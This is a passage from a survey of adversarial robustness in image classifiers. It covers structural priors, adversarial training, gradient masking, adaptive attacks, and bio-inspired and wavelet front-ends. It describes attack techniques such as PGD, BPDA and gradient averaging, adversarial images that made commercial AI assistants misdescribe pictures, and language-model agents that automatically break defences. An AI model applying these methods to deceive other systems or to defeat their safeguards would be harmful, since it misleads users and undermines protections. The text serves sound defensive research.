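# Structural priors in deep networks: does architecture make models robust to adversarial attack and shifted data?

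## What a structural prior is, and what robustness means

A deep neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets those weights from examples, but before training, the designer chooses which units connect to which, which weights must be equal, and what operation each layer performs. These choices form the architecture, which rules out some functions and makes others easier to learn. A structural prior is an assumption about the data that is built into the architecture rather than learned from examples. Researchers also call it an architectural inductive bias.

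Much of the interest in structural priors comes from two weaknesses of image classifiers. An attacker can make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer by changing a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Accuracy also drops without an attacker when fog or a different camera makes images unlike the training images. The first weakness seemed academic for a long time, but it no longer does. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used only attack techniques about a decade old to make commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, confidently describe things that their images did not show. Some proposed remedies change how a network trains, and others change its architecture in the hope that building in the right assumptions will prevent these mistakes.

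### Convolution as an example

CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A layer might turn this list into a 32-by-32 map of numbers, each recording how strongly some feature, such as a vertical edge, appears at that spot. If every output depends on every input, the layer needs 3,072 × 1,024 weights, a little over three million. If each output depends only on the 3-by-3 patch around it, the layer needs 27 weights per output, or 27,648 in all. If all outputs also share the same 27 weights, the layer is a convolution and has only 27 weights in total.

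The saving comes from assuming that neighbouring pixels are related and that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting in every other part. These assumptions suit photographs but not a table of hospital records, where the third column means something different from the fourth.

A prior can also favour some functions without ruling out the rest. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) contrasts convolutional networks, which work on local patches, with vision transformers, which convert the image into a sequence of vectors and use self-attention to relate any part to any other. A transformer may come to attend mostly to neighbouring patches, but it has to learn this from data because its design doesn't enforce locality as a convolution's does.

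Two properties describe what a prior does when the input changes. Write T for a transformation of the input, such as a shift one pixel to the right. A function f is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that the output stays the same. It is equivariant if

f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is a fixed transformation of the output, so that the output changes in a predictable way. Convolution is equivariant to shifts. Take a one-dimensional "image" (0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0) and a filter that subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour. The output is (0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0). Move the input one place to the right and the output becomes (0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0), the same pattern one place along. Taking the maximum of the output gives 5 both times, and that last step has turned equivariance into invariance. Classifiers usually need both: the early layers should keep track of where things are, while the final label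 should not depend on it. Real convolutional networks manage this only approximately, because images have borders and most networks discard some positions between layers.

### Adversarial examples and the linear case

Suppose a classifier f assigns the correct label y to an input x. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y although ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. Researchers rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to about 3% of its range. For ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes,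 the usual budget is 4/255.

The definition assumes that a small change never alters what the picture shows, which is mostly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people attacked CIFAR-10 images and estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly a tenth of them. Their human study was small, but it suggests that the highest realistic score on this test is near 90%.

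How can changes of 3% matter at all? The simplest possible classifier already gives most of the answer. Let it compute a score s = w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight, and choose "cat" when the score is positive. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ. An attacker who may move each value by at most ε does best to move every one of them the full distance, upwards where the weight is negative and downwards where it is positive. The score then falls by exactly

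ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further.

Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01, with mixed signs. At ε = 8/255, an attack changes the score by only about 0.0003 per pixel value, but these contributions all have the same sign and add up to 0.96. With random noise of the same size per pixel, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The attack's effect is larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise will therefore almost never flip an image with a score of 0.5, but an attacker can flip it using just over half the allowed change per pixel.

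For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, the same ratio is 388. A classifier with more inputs usually has smaller weights. But if the weights shrink just enough to keep the response to random noise constant, the change an attacker can cause in the output still grows with the square root of the number of inputs. To cancel that growth, the weights would have to be inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

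Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy popularized this linear argument in the mid-2010s. A deep network is not linear, but close to any image its gradient takes the place of w, so an attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. The argument shows how tiny changes could add up, but it does not prove that trained networks have weights that allow this. Measurements show that they do. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images scores 0% under attack at 8/255.

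### Robustness to shifted data

The factor of 55 is also a reason to distinguish robustness to attack from robustness to distribution shift. Under attack, an input counts as correct only if the model's answer stays right under every perturbation in the budget, so a single bad direction among thousands is enough to make it count as wrong. Under distribution shift, where the data met in use differ from the training data, nobody searches for that direction. Robustness then depends on average accuracy on the new data, which a rare bad direction hardly affects.

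Some tests of shifted data use common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow or heavy compression, which a program can add to an existing test set. As Gupta and Passerone recount, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark from 75 such corruptions (15 types at five levels of severity). CIFAR-10-C does the same for the smaller CIFAR-10 images. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, contains sequences in which a picture changes gradually. Other tests shift, rotate or rescale the input, and built-in symmetries should matter most in these.

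The hardest kind of data shift to simulate is a newly collected dataset with the same classes but images from other places, times or instruments. Medical imaging is the standard example, since hospitals differ in their patients, protocols and machines. No formula describes these differences, so a designer has no obvious symmetry to build into the network.

A network can have one kind of robustness without the other. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist attacks managed 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that such training helps on average across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. One attack-resistant network in their tables reaches 82.82% there, against 73.46% for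 the ordinary one, but it is also much larger and saw extra data, so its training method does not explain the whole gain. On ImageNet-C, a comparable attack-resistant network does worse than the ordinary one, at 36.09% against 39.48%, because its accuracy on clean images is eight points lower.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

The standard defence against attacks leaves the architecture alone. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L, a measure of error, small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

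minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack. In the recipe that Bartoldson and colleagues follow, the attack is projected gradient descent (PGD) with ten steps from a random starting perturbation. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any value that differs from the original by more than 8/255 back to that limit. Training then updates the network's weights on the attacked images and repeats the process on the next batch.

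Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and data. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but their best model trained on 300 million synthetic ones from an image generator. It used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a remarkable amount for classifying images of 32 by 32 pixels.

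Robust models also lose accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 184 robust models by comparing each with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has the same small images in 100 classes. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the CIFAR-10 loss rises slightly to 7.9. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but there is clearly a loss.

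### The scores to beat

A claim that some architecture "achieves 50% robust accuracy" is hard to judge without other results to compare it with, so the table gives the figures that Croce and colleagues list for an ordinary network and for the best model on each test. The attack rows show robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack used is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, or a stronger attack where someone has found one. The corruption rows show average accuracy on the corrupted images.

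| Test | Ordinary network | Best listed model | Clean accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0% | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10, attack, ℓ2 0.5 | 0% | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| CIFAR-100, attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | no entry | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, attack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0% | 59.68% | 78.62% |
| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions | 73.46% | 92.78% | 96.56% |
| ImageNet-C, corruptions | 39.48% | 67.55% | 81.38% |

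The CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 is the model by Bartoldson and colleagues, a very large WideResNet, which is a type of convolutional network. The ImageNet leader is a transformer, Swin-L. Both were trained on attacked images. The top of the list has not changed for some time. In July 2026 Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same CIFAR-10 model first.

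Most new architectures are first tested in much smaller networks, so 73.71% is the wrong comparison for them. A ResNet-18, a common 18-layer convolutional network, reaches 52.48% on RobustBench with no additional images, and a close variant reaches 58.50% with 100 million synthetic ones. Training recipes have also improved with the architecture held fixed. The WideResNet-34-10 that Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented in 2018 scores 44.04%, while a later WideResNet-34-10, also trained without extra images, scores 58.04%. If a proposal changes both the architecture and the recipe, its whole gain may therefore come from the recipe.

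AutoAttack overstates the robustness of MeanSparse, an added component that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 model raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, which Bunzel, whose comparison uses only AutoAttack scores, reports as the record. But an attack adapted to the component lowered the score to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same model without it. On ImageNet, an adapted attack likewise lowered the best MeanSparse model's score from 62.12% to 58.92%.

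### Why look to architecture

The most obvious reason to build robustness into the architecture is to save computation. A designer chooses a fixed filter or a built-in symmetry once, and the network can then be trained without running an attack at every training step. A symmetry may also save data, since the network need not see an object at every position or angle to treat it consistently. For small networks the computational argument is weaker than it was, because faster forms of adversarial training have improved and a prior now has to beat them. These "fast" methods replace the ten-step attack with a single step, but they are prone to a sudden collapse in which the network resists the one-step attack and nothing stronger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a safeguard for a fast method that otherwise collapses in half its runs. With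 the safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Under a second strong set of attacks it scored 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step method.

The linear case suggests how a prior could work. An attacker can change the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a design can reduce this change by keeping the sum small or by filtering out the input patterns to which the score responds most. Smoothing filters, codes that set weak responses to zero, and limits on a network's slope are all attempts to do this. A limit on slope can also support a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer.

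Structural priors are also attractive because the designer doesn't have to specify the threat in advance. Adversarial training prepares a network for perturbations of one norm and one budget, and the fog result shows how badly that preparation can transfer to other kinds of change. If a network treats a rotated object as the same object, it will do so whether an attacker or a tilted camera caused the rotation. Human vision is a reason to hope that such general robustness is possible, since people still recognise about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, presumably without having practised on similar ones. But that result alone can't show whether the robustness comes from the structure of the visual system or from a lifetime of visual experience.

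Finally, scaling up current methods will not be enough. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted curves to the results. From these curves, they estimate that adversarial training would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human performance on CIFAR-10, or some 3,000 years of work for 25,000 top-end processors. They conclude that progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. The extrapolation spans nine powers of ten, so the exact figure is unreliable. It is also based on only eight networks, all WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights, and a different architecture might follow a better curve. So far, the redesigned networks on the leaderboard have improved the record only slightly. For example, a modified WideResNet from 2023 raised the record at the time from 70.69% to 71.07%.

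## How robustness claims are tested: the k-winners-take-all network

Nobody can try every perturbation within the budget, so a robust-accuracy score depends on the attack as well as the network. The score is an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Better attacks lowered the k-winners-take-all network's score from about 50% to almost zero.

### Keeping only the largest activations

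Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, and an activation function modifies them before they reach the next layer. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed keeping the k largest numbers in the whole layer and setting the rest to zero:

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

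Because layers differ in size, the designer fixes the fraction of winners, called the sparsity ratio γ, rather than k. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 65,536 outputs keeps 6,553 of them. Nothing else in the network has to change, and finding the winners takes little extra computation. The structural prior is sparsity, the assumption that a small share of the units can represent any one image. The idea goes back to models of neural circuits from the 1980s.

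Xiao and colleagues hoped to gain robustness from a side effect of this rule: jumps in the network's output. Suppose two units have outputs of 2.00 and 1.99 and only one can win. The next layer multiplies the first by 3 and the second by −3, so it receives 6.00. If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 2.01, the second unit wins and the next layer receives −6.03. ReLU cannot cause such a jump, because a unit's output shrinks to zero before the unit switches off. In general the jump is (wⱼ − wᵢ)·a, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the next layer's weights for the old and new winner and a is the value at which they tie. A smaller γ raises the output a unit needs to win, which increases a and therefore the size of the jumps.

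A wide layer has many units near the threshold, so almost any change to the image moves some of them across it. Xiao and colleagues proved a version of this for a layer with random weights. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability a given input shares its set of winners with no input that differs from it in direction by more than a small amount. That amount shrinks as the layer gets wider. The network's output therefore consists of many small linear pieces that do not join at their edges, and an attacker's gradient describes only the piece that contains the image. Xiao and colleagues said they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated".

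Training also uses gradients, but with respect to the weights rather than the image. Xiao and colleagues argue that the jumps do little to disrupt training. In a wide network, different training images activate largely separate sets of units, so a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few images at a time. The training loss is summed over many images, so these few jumps have little effect on the total.

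K-winners-take-all appeared to make networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with ReLU had 0% accuracy under attack, while the same network with k-winners-take-all and γ = 0.1 had 13.1%. With adversarial training, replacing ReLU with k-winners-take-all raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 50.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 78.9%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised robust accuracy by 14 points with adversarial training. Each robust accuracy is the lowest under any of five attacks, four of which used the network's own gradients.

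### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss L changes with each pixel value and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

For a linear classifier this is the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in adversarial training, repeats the move with a smaller step size α:

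xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where Π brings any value that has left the budget back to its limit. Attackers often run PGD several times from different random starting points, and one success is enough to count the image as misclassified.

PGD can still fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy, as two causes. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Multiplying all the network's class scores by 100 leaves every decision the same, but it moves the winning probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Something similar happened with a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues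 trained in 2019. A gradient attack using cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. The first of its four attacks is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, each time going back to the best point found so far. The second is the same procedure with a different loss,

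−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, this loss is −0.5, and with scores of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, so rescaling cannot hide the gradient. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

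Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that use no randomness and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one. For 13 of the models, the difference was more than ten percentage points. One of the 13 was a k-winners-take-all network, a DenseNet-121 whose robust accuracy was reported as 52.4% but was 18.50% under AutoAttack.

Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no information about the inside of the network, left only 20.44% of images correctly classified. The two versions of PGD, which use the network's gradients, left 39.99% and 32.34%, and FAB had no effect. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should never do worse than one without it, so the gradients must have been misleading. More random search lowered the accuracy further. RobustBench now lists 7.40% for this model, after one extra run of the first PGD version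 and 30 of Square Attack.

### Gradient masking and the ways round it

Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist close to the image, but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. The problem was well known by the time Xiao and colleagues wrote. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) had examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without proof, to be robust against white-box attackers, who know the architecture and the weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence's own design makes unreliable for an attack. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defences completely and one partially. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, which were both forms of adversarial training.

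A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker by adding a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to get past such a step. The attack runs the network unchanged to compute its output, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp. If a defence only cleans up the image, the substitute can be the identity function, because the cleaned image resembles the original. The gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. Adapting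 the attack with BPDA also removed MeanSparse's apparent gain on the RobustBench leaderboard.

Randomness spoils gradients in another way. If a network resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it, a perturbation that works for one random draw may fail for the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws t of the random step:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

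The inventors of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and reduced the accuracy to zero. Stochastic activation pruning, another of the nine defences, randomly switches off units inside the network. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat it.

| Defence | Test | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
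|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, images first classified correctly | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The second row is the most worrying because adding thermometer encoding made the network easier to attack. Adversarial training alone scored 47% in the same study.

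An attacker can also do without gradients. If a network rounds its final scores to many decimal places, the scores change in tiny steps, and the gradient is zero on every step. Comparing the scores at two points some distance apart still shows which direction raises them. Attacks that work this way need only the network's scores, and some need only its final answer.

The last remedy is transfer, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a model that is easier to attack and tries them on the target. It works best when the two models are nearly the same. One network on RobustBench adds a block based on differential equations to an existing adversarially trained model. Under AutoAttack, the combined network's accuracy is 71.28%, which looks like an improvement on the original model's 66.56%. Adversarial examples built on the original model lower the combined network's accuracy to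 64.20%.

### Averaging over the jumps

Xiao and colleagues knew about these attacks but argued that their network was a different case. They knew of no smooth function that could replace k-winners-take-all in a backward pass, and they argued that even if one existed, its errors would build up from layer to layer until the gradient was useless. They also tested transfer attacks and found them weaker than PGD, including attacks transferred from an independently trained copy of the same network, which they called the strongest black-box attack.

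Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose this network because it is designed to mask gradients. If it had withstood their attacks, the common view that gradient masking is a basic flaw would have been wrong. They used the released code to test ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

They first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, where the original tests had used at most 40. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from a clean image, changing the input by no more than 0.1%. Even over this tiny distance, the loss repeatedly jumped from one roughly constant level to another. The attacker is allowed to change the input by about thirty times as much as the plot covers. A gradient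 is accurate for the plateau on which it is computed, but an attacker can learn very little from it about the rest of the region.

This suggested looking at a much larger neighbourhood at once. Tramèr and colleagues drew random noise vectors δ with a standard deviation of 8/255, the size of the budget itself. They added each vector to the image and also subtracted it, computed the gradient both times, and averaged the results:

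g(x) ∝ Σ_δ [ ∇ₓL(x + δ, y) + ∇ₓL(x − δ, y) ], with 20,000 noisy copies in all.

The attack averages over many noisy copies of one image, which mostly cancels the peculiarities of single plateaus and leaves the trend they share. The network can be trained for much the same reason, since training smooths out the jumps by adding up many images.

After 100 steps in these averaged directions, the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained network fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the 50.0% figure, but the original paper reports 50.7%.) The attack needs two million gradient calculations per image, which is a lot of computation. But a defence that only slows attacks does not make the network's errors any rarer, and Athalye and colleagues had already warned against counting the computation an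 attack requires as robustness.

The network scored only 0.16% even though it had been through adversarial training. The same ResNet-18 with ReLU scored 43.6% in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Stronger attacks would probably lower that figure too, but Croce and Hein mostly found drops of a few points for conventional adversarially trained networks. With the new activation, the network therefore lost nearly all of the protection that adversarial training normally gives. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training. If PGD cannot find the real adversarial examples, the network never trains on them.

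They did not need a smooth replacement for k-winners-take-all, and they left it as an exercise for the reader to find one.

### Warning signs

Most of the following signs of gradient masking come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last two from the tests of the k-winners-take-all network.

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. PGD can do everything FGSM can and then improve on it, so if it does worse, the gradients are leading it astray.
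- An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has it. Square Attack did so here. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, examples transferred from another network left 67% accuracy while the white-box attack left 80%.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Accuracy stays above zero under an enormous budget. If an attacker may change pixel values by half their range, every image can become the same uniform grey, and no classifier can tell grey squares apart. An attack that still fails at that budget is a bad attack.
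- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- The loss jumps around during the attack when it should climb.
- Extra steps or restarts keep lowering the score, which means that the original attack stopped too early.

Xiao and colleagues checked for the second sign and reported not seeing it. Their ordinarily trained network kept 62.6% accuracy against transferred examples and 13.3% against PGD, so PGD was the stronger attack, as it should be. But transfer attacks were too weak for this comparison. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness or less. An attack that queried the network directly would have revealed the problem.

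A clean result on such a list is therefore weak evidence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) has a much longer list, but calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and notes that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not meet all of them. Researchers also need to test a proposed defence with an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works.

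### Who designs the adaptive attack

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with what its inventors called an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences, including the k-winners-take-all network, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. All but one of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The inventors had typically reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what would break their own. One defence passed its scores through the function log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. On a computer the function made the gradients unstable, and deleting it was enough to break the defence.

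Adaptive attacks have also been effective outside image classification. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for networks that classify the points of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They built adaptive attacks for seven, three of which changed the architecture. All seven were less robust than their inventors had reported, and some did worse than an undefended network. A first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another, which is little effort compared with inventing a defence.

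Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. This is true of a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack, but a language-model agent can read the defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how well such agents do. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 37% of those left as researchers had released them. Success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on the released defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the released defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

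In the first version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. The benchmark then held 24 exercises and 51 real implementations, and an agent broke a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean inputs. Each attack had four stages: getting the defended network running in a standard form, making it differentiable, mounting a one-step attack and extending that to an iterative one. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on real code at the time, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Much of the difficulty came from software problems, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow. But some failures came from mistakes that human evaluators had also made for years. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the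 agent could follow them without getting any closer to an adversarial example, and it never found the fix.

These figures are probably out of date. The benchmark's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model from 2026, and nobody appears to have published newer scores elsewhere. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new gradient-based attacks on language models that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. The agents repeatedly modified an attack and kept the changes that raised its success rate. The same search could be run against an image classifier.

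## First layers modelled on the visual cortex, and wavelets

The k-winners-take-all network takes one idea, sparsity, from models of neural circuits. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues copied far more of the brain. They replaced the first layer of an ordinary convolutional network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They used recordings from monkeys to set the model's details, and named the layer the VOneBlock and the networks built on it VOneNets. The structural prior is the assumption that features useful for primate vision will also be useful to a classifier. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2022) describes some evidence for this assumption. Dapello, Marques and colleagues had found that networks whose activity better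 predicted V1 recordings also tended to be harder to attack.

### From monkey cells to a network layer

The VOneBlock starts with a bank of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ).

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by an angle θ, f sets how closely spaced the stripes are, σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch, and φ shifts the stripes within it. The filter responds strongly wherever the image contains an edge or texture of similar direction and spacing. The VOneBlock draws θ, f and the sizes at random from distributions that physiologists measured in monkey V1, and training never changes them, whereas an ordinary network learns its first filters from the training images. Physiologists measure stripe spacing in cycles per degree of visual angle, so the designer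 also has to choose how many degrees wide the picture is. VOneNets for ImageNet use a width of 8 degrees, or 28 pixels per degree. A cell that responds best to 4 cycles per degree therefore becomes a filter whose stripes repeat every 7 pixels.

The second stage imitates two kinds of V1 neuron, with 256 channels for each. A simple cell sets negative filter outputs to zero, just as ReLU does. A complex cell combines two copies of a filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

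c = √(s₀² + s₉₀²).

If stripes in the image match the filter but differ from it in phase by ψ, the two copies respond with A cos ψ and A sin ψ, and c equals A for every ψ. Complex cells are therefore nearly invariant to small shifts, while simple cells are not.

The last stage adds noise. When a monkey sees the same image twice, a given neuron fires a different number of times, and in V1 the variance of that number is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the VOneBlock's version as

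z → z + N(0, az + b)/a, with a = 0.35 and b = 0.07,

where N(0, v) is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance v. The expression az + b converts an activation z into the expected number of spikes in 25 milliseconds, and b is the neuron's spontaneous activity. For z = 2 the expected count is 0.77 and its standard deviation 0.88, which becomes 2.5 after division by a. The noise is then larger than the activation itself. The network draws fresh noise every time it processes an image, in training and in use. A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network expects, and everything after that point learns in the usual way from ordinary images.

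### Small budgets and standard ones

VOneNets seemed about as robust as adversarially trained networks, without the extra computation of running an attack during training. But their inventors had used PGD with ℓ∞ budgets of only 1/1020 and 1/255, a sixteenth and a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retrained a slightly modified VOneNet with a ResNet-50 behind the VOneBlock. They attacked it at those budgets and larger ones, using 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 images.

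| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.4% | 72.9% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The gain at small budgets is large. An attacker needs more than four times the budget to do the same damage to the VOneNet as to the ordinary network. Averaged over six weak attacks, two each in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms (ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values), the VOneNet scored 50.5% and the ordinary network 16.4%. But the VOneNet's 1.2% at 4/255 is far below the 59.68% of the best ImageNet model on RobustBench. Machiraju and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2022 with AutoAttack's version of PGD. The VOneNet held up well at the smallest budgets but gained little at 4/255 and 8/255, where adversarially trained networks did much better.

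Su and Kempe ran the test on CIFAR-10 with the standard perturbation size of 8/255, replacing the first layer of a three-layer convolutional network with the VOneBlock. Because the noise makes each gradient unreliable, their PGD attack averaged ten gradients at each of its 20 steps. The VOneNet kept 9.47% accuracy, which fell to 0.93% with the noise removed. An adversarially trained network of similar size kept 31.49%, and a network that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack.

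### Wavelets in place of monkey cells

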